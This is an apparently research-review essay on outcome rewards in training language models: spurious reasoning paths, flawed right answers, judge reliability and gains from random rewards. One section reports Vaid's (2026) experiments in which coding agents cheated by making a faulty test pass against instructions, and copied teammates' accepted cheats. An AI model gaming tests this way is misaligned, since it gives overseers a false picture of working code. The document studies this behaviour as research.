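A stricter reward can distinguish reasoning paths that earn the same reward on a single answer. In *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples*, Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues (2017) trained a system to write programs that check whether a sentence is true of a picture. For example, one sentence states that a small yellow item isn't touching any wall. Because there are only two possible answers, a random program has a 1/2 chance of being right about one picture. Each sentence in the dataset comes with four pictures, so they rewarded only programs that were right about all four, which cuts the chance of succeeding by luck to 1/16.

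Rewarding the program for each picture separately gave an accuracy of 58.2%, barely better than the 55.3% from always answering "true". The joint reward raised accuracy to 85.7%, and raised the share of sentences for which the program was right about all four pictures from 11.2% to 67.4%.

The 1/16 chance applies to programs that have nothing to do with the sentence. A program that ignores only the word "small" might agree with the correct program on 90% of pictures, and so pass all four about 66% of the time. Extra inputs therefore remove unrelated programs much faster than nearly correct ones, unless someone chooses the inputs to expose a particular mistake.

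The joint reward alone was also not enough. Goldman and colleagues' own version of Guu and colleagues' method reached only 53.2% accuracy on this dataset. Their best system started from a model trained on examples generated from 106 hand-annotated sentence patterns. It also stored past programs with their average rewards. To build the store, they replaced words such as "yellow" and "3" with labels for colour and number, so that many sentences shared one pattern and one set of scores. Without the store, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 77.2%. Feedback in this system seems to work against spurious paths, because a program pattern that passes by luck on one sentence fails on other sentences with the same pattern, which lowers its average reward.

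Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021), in *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, compared programs for different sentences directly. One sentence says that there is a yellow object above a black object, and another says that there are two boxes with a yellow object above a black object. The shared phrase should produce the same program parts in both. Their consistency reward for a program z, with a related sentence x′, is

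consistency reward = sum over passing programs z′ for x′ of (probability of z′ × overlap between z and z′)

The system rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 over the programs the search finds. The overlap is the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and extra parts. If z′ translates the phrase with the functions "yellow", "above" and "black", a program with the same three functions scores 1 and one with only "yellow" and "black" scores 0.8. The system adds this score to the ordinary reward, so passing programs no longer all get the same reward.

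On the public test set, the share of sentences with all four pictures right rose from 61.3% to 71.0%. Most of the gain came from redesigning the programming language so that a phrase could keep the same translation in different sentences, which alone brought the share to 69.6%. The consistency reward added the remaining 1.4 points, but it counts a mistake that the model makes in both sentences as agreement.

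Agarwal and colleagues learned an additional reward from features such as program length, and tuned it so that the trained model did better on questions held out from training. Their full method improved on earlier results by 1.2 and 2.4 percentage points on two datasets of questions about tables. The approach needs held-out questions on which the spurious programs fail.

### Cheats that spread by copying

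A rewarded error can also spread without training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong value, so every correct solution failed that test. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong value it expected.

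Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which the system labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The teams produced these records themselves, so the two groups may also have differed in how tempting their problems were to cheat on. Vaid therefore planted records that differed only in the number of accepted cheats. Showing one accepted cheat instead of none raised cheating from 44% to 96% in the OpenAI model used for most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% in the older GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

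With no cheat in view, 44% of agents in teams cheated, compared with 7% of agents working alone. One sentence in the team instructions, stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, seems to explain most of the difference. When Vaid showed that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated.

Under the score rule, a failure lowers a path's score and makes the system less likely to use it, but agents that copy from a record may reuse a path even after it has been rejected. In Vaid's experiments, most agents still copied a cheat labelled as rejected in the record, and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. The record of a rejected cheat still contains working code that passes the test. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated. That figure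 is harder to interpret, because 33% of agents in the first team experiment had cheated before there was anything to copy.

Copying also works faster than reinforcement, since a single example was enough, whereas a score or a policy usually changes over many updates. But it fades sooner, because the models' parameters never changed and the effect depended on what was in the agent's context. In one experiment, Vaid gave the agent a second problem in the same conversation, this time with nothing in the record. The cheating rate on the second problem was 70% if the first had come with an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

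Copying can still reinforce cheating within a single problem. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12%. The cheating didn't carry over to a second problem, where none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

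A memory that retrieves past solutions by score could combine the two processes. An accepted cheat would get a high score, so more agents would see it, and their accepted copies would raise the score further. Lowering the score after an audit would help only if the system then stopped showing the cheat. Vaid didn't test such a memory and lists its long-term effects as an open problem. The experiments also leave out the competition that Guu and colleagues worried about, because a correct solution could never pass.

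### Training on many problems together

The calculations for the yellow-hat program concern one training example at a time. Guu and colleagues note that training on many examples may break the loop. If many sentences mention a yellow hat, a program that looks for a yellow hat works for all of them, while the spurious programs differ from scene to scene, with one referring to a red shirt and another to position 2. The updates towards the correct program then add up, and those towards the spurious ones may cancel out.

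With a 99-to-1 split in every example, the combined push towards the correct translation takes about 100 examples to match the push towards any single spurious one. Common phrases may well appear that often in a dataset with thousands of examples, but rare ones won't.

The cancellation also requires that the spurious programs have nothing in common, which isn't always true. Guu and colleagues trained a model with ordinary beam search and marginal likelihood, and when they tested it, it referred to people only by position, never by shirt or hat. Referring to people by position can produce a passing program in every training scene, so the updates towards this habit can add up too.

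Misra, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Shaping and Generalized Update Equations for Semantic Parsing from Denotations*, trained a model on a dataset of about 17,500 questions about tables and checked its top program for 100 training questions. Of these programs, 53 were spurious, so many spurious programs evidently survived joint training. They then used a little outside knowledge to steer the search towards programs that shared words with the question or contained a function expected to match one of its words, such as a maximum function for "most". This reduced the number of spurious programs to 23 and raised test accuracy from 43.7% to 49.7%.

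Their comparison of weights suggests otherwise. Giving all passing programs equal weight produced a test accuracy of 31.3%, while putting all the weight on the most likely one produced 41.6%. If early leads were mostly accidental, favoring the leader should have lowered accuracy. A likely explanation is that the model's probabilities already reflect what worked on other questions, so the leading program is more often correct than a random passing one. Guu and colleagues similarly expected equal weights to help early in training but hurt once the policy is more reliable.

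Misra and colleagues made their count at the end of training, so we can't tell from it whether the spurious programs had gained probability or only failed to lose it. To show that errors reinforce themselves, an experiment would have to follow a spurious path through training on many problems and find that its share of probability keeps rising, even though other problems reward the correct path and not the spurious one. The model that referred to people only by position suggests that shortcuts that work on many problems are more likely to keep gaining probability in this way than coincidences that work on one.

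## The view that rewarding right answers favours sound reasoning

Even on a single problem, guesswork and faulty reasoning reach the right answer only some of the time, while sound reasoning usually gets there. A verifier that checks only the answer should therefore reward sound reasoning more often. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) turned this intuition into a theorem about GRPO in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, and Wen and colleagues (2026) presented a revised version at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

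### Why sound reasoning gains on average

The theorem splits each response into a chain of thought, which is the written reasoning, and a final answer. A chain counts as sound if it contains the necessary and accurate steps that lead to the right answer. The reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The theorem assumes that:

- Sound chains end in the right answer more often than unsound ones. If α is the share of sound chains that do and β is the share of unsound chains that do, then α > β. Wen and colleagues call this the Logic Prior and believe that models acquire it in pre-training.
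- The group of rollouts contains both right and wrong answers, so the standard deviation of the rewards isn't zero.
- The group is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be close to their expected values.

Sound chains don't always succeed, so α is usually below 1. Alibaba (2026) describes a model that reached the right result, double-checked it, and changed it to a wrong one.

Let s be the probability that the model's next chain is sound. The mean reward is then

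μ = sα + (1 − s)β

and, with σ for the standard deviation, the average advantages are

sound chains: (α − μ)/σ = (1 − s)(α − β)/σ

unsound chains: (β − μ)/σ = −s(α − β)/σ

If α is greater than β, sound chains have a positive average advantage and unsound chains have a negative one. The average update therefore makes sound chains more likely, and Wen and colleagues conclude that s rises monotonically.

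Suppose 20% of a model's chains are sound, and sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time, while unsound ones reach it 30% of the time. The mean reward is 0.42 and the standard deviation is about 0.49.

| Rollout | Share of all rollouts | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Sound chain, right answer | 18% | +1.18 |
| Sound chain, wrong answer | 2% | −0.85 |
| Unsound chain, right answer | 24% | +1.18 |
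| Unsound chain, wrong answer | 56% | −0.85 |

More than half of the right answers here are flawed positives, and each gets the same advantage as a sound solution. The update still favours sound reasoning because most unsound chains end in a wrong answer, so the average advantage is +0.97 for sound chains and −0.24 for unsound ones. In the single-parameter model used earlier, one update at a learning rate of 1 raises s from 20% to about 23%. If α and β stay the same, the share of flawed positives among right answers falls from 57% to 52%.

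The answer key can be seen as a test of whether reasoning is sound. It accepts a share α of sound chains and a share β of unsound ones, so its Youden's index is J = α − β. Wen and colleagues in effect assume that J is positive, though they don't put it this way. The theorem then matches the J > 0 case of Rad and colleagues' equation, with "sound" and "unsound" replacing "right" and "wrong".

Here too, an unsound path that succeeds unusually often can gain probability while unsound paths as a whole lose it, and s keeps rising only while α exceeds β. Wen and colleagues expect the gap between α and β to widen, because better reasoning raises α and the loss of false beliefs lowers β. But training also makes the unsound paths that fail less likely, which pushes β up.

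They acknowledge that the Logic Prior can fail when a model has a bias or false belief that still leads to the right answer. They suspect this explains the poor readability and mixed languages in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples. They also say the theorem covers only the optimisation process and doesn't guarantee better reasoning on new questions.

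### Counting right answers only when the reasoning passes

Researchers often measure a model by Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts gives the right answer. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c are right, the usual estimate is

Pass@K = 1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that all K chosen attempts are wrong.

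With a large K, lucky guesses can raise this measure a lot. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of finding the answer to a given problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen and colleagues therefore introduced CoT-Pass@K, which uses the same formula but counts an attempt only if the answer is right and a judge approves the reasoning. If three of eight attempts have the right answer and the judge approves the reasoning in only one of those three, Pass@4 is 93% and CoT-Pass@4 is 50%.

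Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had made by training Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 maths problems with DAPO, a method that builds on GRPO. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a smaller model specialised in reasoning, judged each chain three times. They reported results for chains it approved at least once, at least twice or all three times.

On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the untrained model's Pass@K caught up with the trained model's as K grew. The trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which appeared after Qwen2.5-32B's training data was collected. Wen and colleagues plot these results but don't give the gap as a number.

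One example shows what the judge removed. The problem concerns a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola and its diagonals crossing at the origin. The task is to find the greatest number that is less than the square of one diagonal for every such rhombus. Qwen2.5-32B assumed that the rhombus was a square, then placed the crossing point on the hyperbola instead of at the origin, but still got the right answer, 480.

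The advantage was much smaller on two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC23, and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. It was also absent for Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, whose starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had already learned from a stronger model. The two had similar CoT-Pass@K at large K on both AIME sets. Wen and colleagues suspect that the starting model already had most of the skills that this kind of training can teach.

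### How early the gain appears

To see when reasoning improved, Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training. Their model solved about 44% of the AIME 2024 problems at the first attempt, compared with more than 50% for the original. Among right answers to training problems, the share with approved reasoning rose within the first 20 steps (320 gradient updates), as did CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024.

They also measured reasoning quality without relying on the judge. They fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen2.5-32B on chains from different stages of training, then tested the copies on AIME problems. Later chains produced better copies, and a copy trained on the finished model's chains solved about as many problems on the first attempt as the finished model did. This is good evidence that the chains became more useful for training, but it doesn't show that they became sound. Chains that the judge had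 rejected also generally made better training material when they came from later stages, so either many of them had only minor faults or a model can still learn a lot from a flawed chain.

The same run shows a limit to the effect. After 400 steps, the model answered many of the training questions correctly almost every time. On these questions, the median share of right answers that had approved reasoning was only about 0.7. When every answer in a group is right, all the advantages are zero, so the flaws in the reasoning stay. Wen and colleagues say that rewards for right answers alone may be unable to fix them.

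If nearly every answer is right and about 30% of the chains are unsound, unsound chains must also reach the right answer nearly every time. On these questions, β has therefore risen almost to α, although Wen and colleagues expected it to fall.

### Flawed positives that persist

Ding and colleagues found that 20–40% of right answers from three models rested on flawed reasoning. To see how this share changes with learning, they first approximated the stages of learning by sorting problems by how often a model solved them. Flawed reasoning was common among right answers to problems the model rarely solved, and much less common for problems it usually solved. But this compares easy problems with hard ones for a fixed model. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its accuracy rose steadily while the flawed share of right answers stayed at around 30%.

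The theorem concerns the share of sound chains among *all* rollouts, so it is compatible with a flat share of flawed reasoning among right answers. Suppose accuracy rises from 20% to 60% while 30% of right answers remain flawed. Solutions that are both sound and right rise from 14% to 42% of rollouts, and flawed positives rise from 6% to 18%. Sound reasoning becomes more common, as the theorem leads us to expect, but flawed positives triple along with it. If all sound chains succeed, β must have risen from about 7% to 31%.

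In another trial, Ding and colleagues gave flawed positives the same reward as wrong answers. Compared with ordinary rewards, the model improved more slowly at first but later did clearly better on AIME 2024. They conclude that flawed positives help a model learn while it can rarely produce a full solution, but later limit its progress. That is plausible, but the trial doesn't fully isolate the harm from rewarding flawed positives, because Qwen3-32B identified them and so added information about individual solutions that the answer key doesn't contain.

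The share of right answers with flawed reasoning depends heavily on the type of question. After ordinary training of Qwen2.5-32B, it was 15.5% on AIME 2024 and 10.9% on AIME 2025, but 45.7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. A manual check of 20 right answers from each set found flawed reasoning in 4, 1 and 10 of them, respectively. The theorem helps explain the difference, because a random guess is right 25% of the time with four options and 0.1% of the time on the AIME, so the gap between α and β is likely to be smaller in multiple-choice training.

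### Whether the judges can be trusted

Both groups' results depend heavily on using a language model to judge the reasoning. On a benchmark with known labels, Qwen3-32B caught 91% of flawed positives, and 85% of the solutions it flagged were flawed. Wen and colleagues checked many of their judge's verdicts by hand and found them reliable, though they admit their results could also mean the model learned to write chains in which this judge finds no errors.

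A later audit gives more reason to doubt the judge. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, took 720 solutions with right answers and changed one number in the middle of each chain of reasoning. Wen and colleagues' judge accepted 92% of the altered solutions and 90% of the originals. Two larger judges also accepted the altered chains as often as the originals. They rejected many solutions with a wrong final answer, but less often when the chain had been edited to match that answer.

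A judge that misses one changed number might still detect that a solution has treated a rhombus as a square. Taşaltı and colleagues found that requiring approved reasoning lowered scores by an average of 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models, the family that Wen and colleagues studied, and by only 4.1 points for newer models. The measure therefore does detect some problems in the older models' reasoning. But it is weak evidence about subtle errors, and we can infer little from a current model's high score about whether its reasoning is valid.

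Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, distinguish local coherence from validity. A chain is locally coherent if its steps contain no identifiable errors, but the argument as a whole can still be invalid. They trained a very small model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, on school maths problems and had GPT-4o look for errors in its solutions. Among problems the model could solve both before and after training, the share with an error-free solution rose to as much as 96%. But GPT-4o's labels were only 57.8% accurate on a set that people had annotated. Half the solutions in that set had no errors, so labelling every solution error-free would have scored 50%.

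### Reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on

A chain of reasoning can also be irrelevant to the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduces two measures that don't need a judge to look for mistakes.

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures how much the model's answer depends on its chain. It cuts the chain off after each token, makes the model answer immediately, and compares the probability of its original answer with the probability after the full chain:

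CIR = average over cut-off points k of JS(p_k, p_T)

Here p_k is the probability of the answer after k tokens, p_T is its probability after all T tokens, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the yes-or-no distributions with these two probabilities. In bits, the divergence ranges from 0 to 1. It is about 0.53 for probabilities of 10% and 90%, and about 0.01 for 80% and 90%. A CIR near zero means the model would have given much the same answer without its reasoning.

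Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader could get the answer from the chain. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the chain with the final answer removed, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the model gives the same answer both times and 0 if not. *CRoS* (2026) points out that this tests whether the chain contains enough information, not whether it caused the answer. Yu and colleagues call SR permissive because a chain can score 1 even if it leaves out necessary steps.

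They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises in areas such as algebra, logic and matrix manipulation. They ran each task separately, with 20,000 examples. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17, and CIR ended below 0.1 on 18. Tasks that started with high values tended to keep them. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

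On a matrix task, for example, accuracy improved while the reasoning chains shrank until they only restated the operations, without intermediate results. Another model in the study, Llama 3.2-3B, ended up giving only "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions, as its reasoning for a number puzzle.

Yu and colleagues suspected that models could solve many of these tasks without written reasoning, so they trained the same model to answer directly. The model trained to reason was on average about 5 points less accurate than the one trained to answer directly where both measures had ended below 0.15, but 18 points more accurate where at least one had ended high.

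Defenders of Wen and colleagues' view can reply that low CIR and SR scores don't show that the model learned anything unsound. If it can rotate a matrix without writing down the steps, its answer doesn't depend on the written chain. Training on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, by contrast, raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Model size also matters. SR generally improved in the 7B version of Qwen2.5, while most tasks ended with low CIR and SR in the 1.5B version.

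But the reply also limits the theorem, which requires the written reasoning to affect the answer. If a model's answer doesn't depend on its chain, a sound chain can't make the right answer more likely. Then α equals β for that question, and rewarding right answers does nothing on average to favour sound chains. On many of these tasks, the written reasoning hardly affected the answer.

High CIR and SR don't show that reasoning is sound either. The AIME solution that added up the numbers from 1 to 10 would probably score well on both, since its answer follows directly from the sum it wrote. Yu and colleagues' own example of clearer reasoning after training on MATH is also a flawed positive. The task is to find the area of the region where y is at least |x| and at most 3 − |x|, which is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5) and an area of 4.5. The trained model's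 longer, more detailed chain describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), which also has an area of 4.5.

### Making the written reasoning matter

Yu and colleagues tried two ways to raise their measures. First, they fine-tuned the model on a few worked explanations before reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks where CIR and SR had been close to zero, had OpenAI's o3-mini write the explanations, and trained the model to imitate the reasoning but not the final answers.

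Without these explanations, CIR ended at about 0.05 and SR below 0.1. With 64 explanations, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65, and with 512, SR reached about 0.75. Even two or eight explanations helped somewhat. Accuracy levelled off at around 30% without explanations and reached roughly 50–63% with the larger sets. Wen and colleagues also recommend fine-tuning first when a model's reasoning is poor, because fine-tuning should widen the gap between α and β.

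The other approach needs no expert explanations. It adds one of the measures to the reward:

reward = outcome reward + weight × CIR (or SR)

A weight of 1 worked best. Adding either measure generally raised the other as well, and accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome rewards alone. A model could raise its SR by repeating the question in its chain, so Yu and colleagues also calculated a stricter version after removing any paraphrase of the question, and this version rose too.

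The added rewards encourage concrete steps whether or not they are correct. In one resulting chain, the model adds two hexadecimal numbers, gets 0x45befea53, and then answers −0xa. Accuracy also didn't reliably improve on tasks where the starting model almost never succeeded, because neither measure provides information about how to solve the problem.

### When a shortcut works as well as sound reasoning

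If a shortcut reaches the right answer as reliably as sound reasoning does, the Logic Prior is the assumption that eventually fails. It may hold at first, because many unsound chains are bad guesses. Suppose 20% of a model's chains are sound and succeed 90% of the time, 20% use a shortcut that always succeeds on the training problems, and 60% are guesses that succeed 10% of the time. Overall, the unsound chains succeed 32.5% of the time, so α is still well above β.

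The average advantage is +0.93 for sound chains, +1.13 for the shortcut and −0.68 for guesses. Sound reasoning and the shortcut both become more common at first, as guesses become rarer. Once few guesses are left, β approaches 1 while α is still 0.9, and sound reasoning starts to become less common. If sound reasoning and the shortcut both succeeded 90% of the time, the more common one would extend its lead while guesses remained, and after that α would equal β.

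Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* that shortcuts have a further advantage because they are simpler than genuine reasoning and training is biased towards simple solutions. Their theory predicts that a model will come to rely on shortcuts if these already explain the rewards in training and, according to the project page, are easier to learn. More problems of the same kind wouldn't help, because the shortcuts would work on those too. In their analysis, the outcome depends on how well the training problems cover different situations.

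A small change to the AIME problem about Bob's list would stop the flawed solution from earning the reward. If the list had 2,023 sets instead of 2,024, the right answer would be 57 instead of 55. The flawed solution tried only sets of the form {1, 2, …, n}, whose sums jump from 55 to 66, so it could not produce 57.

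## The view that reweighting only selects among paths the model already has

The flawed AIME solution earned its reward only because the model was already inclined to try sets of the form {1, 2, …, n}. Some researchers think RLVR mostly shifts probability among the paths, good and bad, that a model learned in pre-training, and seldom creates new ones. If so, training would rarely teach a model a new kind of mistake, but it would also do little for a model that has no sound path to start with.

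### Why a path that never comes up can't gain

The argument starts from the update rule. For each possible next token, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, write it as

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(learning rate × advantage)

where ∝ means that a final rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the old probability is zero, the new one is zero too, whatever the advantage. Such a path also never appears in a rollout, so the verifier has no chance to reward it. The same limit applies to systems that keep scores on stored solutions, because the score rule can raise or lower an item in the store but can't write one.

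In practice, language models give every token at least a tiny probability, and Chen and colleagues assume this in their proofs. To be reinforced, a path must still be likely enough to turn up during training. A path with a probability of one in a million takes a million attempts, on average, to appear once.

The argument is weaker for long chains made of familiar steps. Suppose a proof needs ten steps, and the model takes the right one 30% of the time at each point. The whole proof then appears about 6 times in a million attempts. If the same steps earn reward on easier problems, and this raises each probability to 60%, the proof appears about 6 times in a thousand. Whether such a proof counts as new is partly a matter of definition, so the view needs a practical test.

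### Pass@K before and after training

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using Pass@K, the share of problems a model solves at least once in K attempts. Pass@1 measures how often a model takes a successful path, while Pass@K with a large K shows roughly how many problems it has any successful path for. The researchers compared open models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR, on maths, code and questions about images. The RLVR-trained models did better at K = 1, but the base models caught up and overtook them as K rose to tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at K = 128.

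In one run they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 hard competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, Pass@1 | Training problems, Pass@256 | Test problems, Pass@1 | Test problems, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

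After step 150, the model kept improving on the training problems but gained little on new ones, and Pass@256 fell on both. Pass@256 can fall because paths become rarer, even if none disappear. A path with a probability of 1% turns up at least once in 256 attempts 92% of the time, but one with a probability of 0.1% does so only 23% of the time.

Such a run also explores little. This one sampled each training problem about 230 times, so a path that started with a probability of 1 in 10,000 had about a 2% chance of appearing, unless training on other problems made it more likely.

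The evidence that training failed to widen the range of solvable problems is stronger than the evidence that it narrowed that range. When Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, three ended marginally above the untrained model's 69.1% on the test problems at K = 256. The trained and untrained models also solved mostly the same problems. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems from AIME 2024, and a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a batch of about 50 coding problems, another trained model solved 20, only one of which the untrained model had not solved.

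Lucky guesses may explain part of the untrained models' success in maths. On AIME problems, a trained 32B model stayed ahead of the untrained one on Wen and colleagues' CoT-Pass@K, a metric meant to exclude such guesses. Yue and colleagues checked some reasoning chains by hand for the hardest AIME problems that each model solved. The untrained model had a valid chain for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model had one for four of six.

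One of the solutions they published as correct shows how hard such checks are. The problem describes 900 residents who own up to four kinds of item and asks how many own all four. Qwen2.5-7B eventually sets up the right equation, but it adds up the owners of each item to 1,924 instead of 2,024, and the overlaps to 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the model gets the right answer, 73. The solution is a flawed positive under Ding and colleagues' definition, even though its method is sound.

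Yue and colleagues also measured how well the untrained model predicted solutions to two AIME problems, token by token. It predicted the trained model's solutions about as well as its own more typical ones, which suggests that it could already produce them, although two problems are a small sample.

A model can learn new paths from another model's solutions. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained to imitate solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat the original at every K. Imitation can raise the probability of text that the model would never have sampled, whereas reinforcement acts only on text the model produces. Yue and colleagues suggest that pre-training makes it hard for reinforcement to get beyond this limit, because most attempts that depart from the model's usual output are nonsense and earn no reward.

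*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found the same pattern in models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on both training and test problems. Neither paper settles what much longer training would do. When Yue and colleagues sampled 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8, Pass@K at large K improved slightly. They left open whether a model trained at a larger scale could overtake the untrained one.

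### Gains from random rewards

If training mostly selects among paths the model already has, even feedback that carries no information might improve the model, provided it happens to strengthen a useful habit. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found this in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which solved 49.4% of MATH-500 before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
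|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rad and colleagues' equation implies that rewarding answers by coin toss should bring no average improvement, and that a verifier that rewards only a wrong answer should do harm, at least on the problems used in training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty verifiers, concludes that strong habits from pre-training can make results differ from these predictions.

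Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to one habit, which they call code reasoning. In 65% of its answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code and then predicted the output itself, since it could not run the code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If the two success rates had stayed the same, the shift alone would have added about 10 points, or roughly half the gain. Shao and colleagues mention avoiding repetition as another habit that training may have strengthened.

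They also changed the habit directly by making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy by 15 points. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Random and incorrect rewards also did little for most Llama and OLMo models and made some of them worse, which suggests that a reward that strengthens existing habits helps only if those habits are good.

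With accurate rewards, the model at first reasoned in code more often, then less often as it got better at solving problems in words. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that accurate rewards taught the model something beyond the habit of reasoning in code. The random-reward result therefore doesn't show that accurate feedback only selects among paths the model already has.

### Disputes about the cause

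The effects of coin-toss rewards should cancel out over many updates. Shao and colleagues attribute the drift to clipping, which stops GRPO from pushing a token's probability up once it has grown by a set amount in a round, typically 20%. A token at 1% reaches this limit at 1.2%, but a token above about 83% can never reach it, because its probability would have to exceed 100%. Clipping can therefore favour tokens that were already likely. In their experiments, random rewards gave no reliable gain without clipping, though individual runs sometimes did well.

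Chen and colleagues disagree. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But that comparison ignores direction. Because random changes largely cancel over many updates, a consistent bias a seventeenth as large as a typical random change would exceed the net effect of the random changes after about 300 updates. So their experiments are stronger evidence than the calculation.

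They argue that random rewards help models that are already strong at the task. Without clipping, a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before training became unstable. It also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained much less. But their theory better explains why strong models are steadier under random rewards than why those models improve, since right answers still get no advantage on average.

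Memorised test problems are another possible cause. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, can reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that uninformative rewards activate memorised answers in Qwen models. On AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after pre-training, Shao and colleagues found that accurate rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Chen and colleagues object that the contaminated 1.5B model didn't benefit in the same way, but contamination also affects their Llama example, whose base model and teacher both show signs of having seen MATH-500.

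Some of the apparent gain may also come from how researchers measured the models' accuracy before training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen's official chat format sharply lowers the accuracy of the untrained models, so training may partly teach them to answer correctly in that format.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports training a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens, preceded by an instruction to solve the maths problem. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, but the result was very different without the instruction. Memorised training problems can't explain the gain. The training contained neither real problems nor information about correctness, so the model must have had most of this ability already. The gain also shows that large improvements from random rewards aren't limited to Qwen.

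### An experiment that changed only the test suite

Unlike a coin toss, which rewards a different set of answers each time, a weak test suite rewards the same wrong programs whenever they appear. Zhang tested whether training with such a suite makes those programs more common. Two groups of runs used GRPO on the same 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps, with five random seeds per group. One group rewarded programs that passed the original tests. The other rewarded programs that passed the extra tests from the larger suite, MBPP+, without running the originals. Zhang ran the experiment first with Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, then with deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B.

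Zhang registered the main comparisons and thresholds before collecting the data, so the results of those comparisons deserve more weight than the exploratory ones, which Zhang chose to calculate afterwards.

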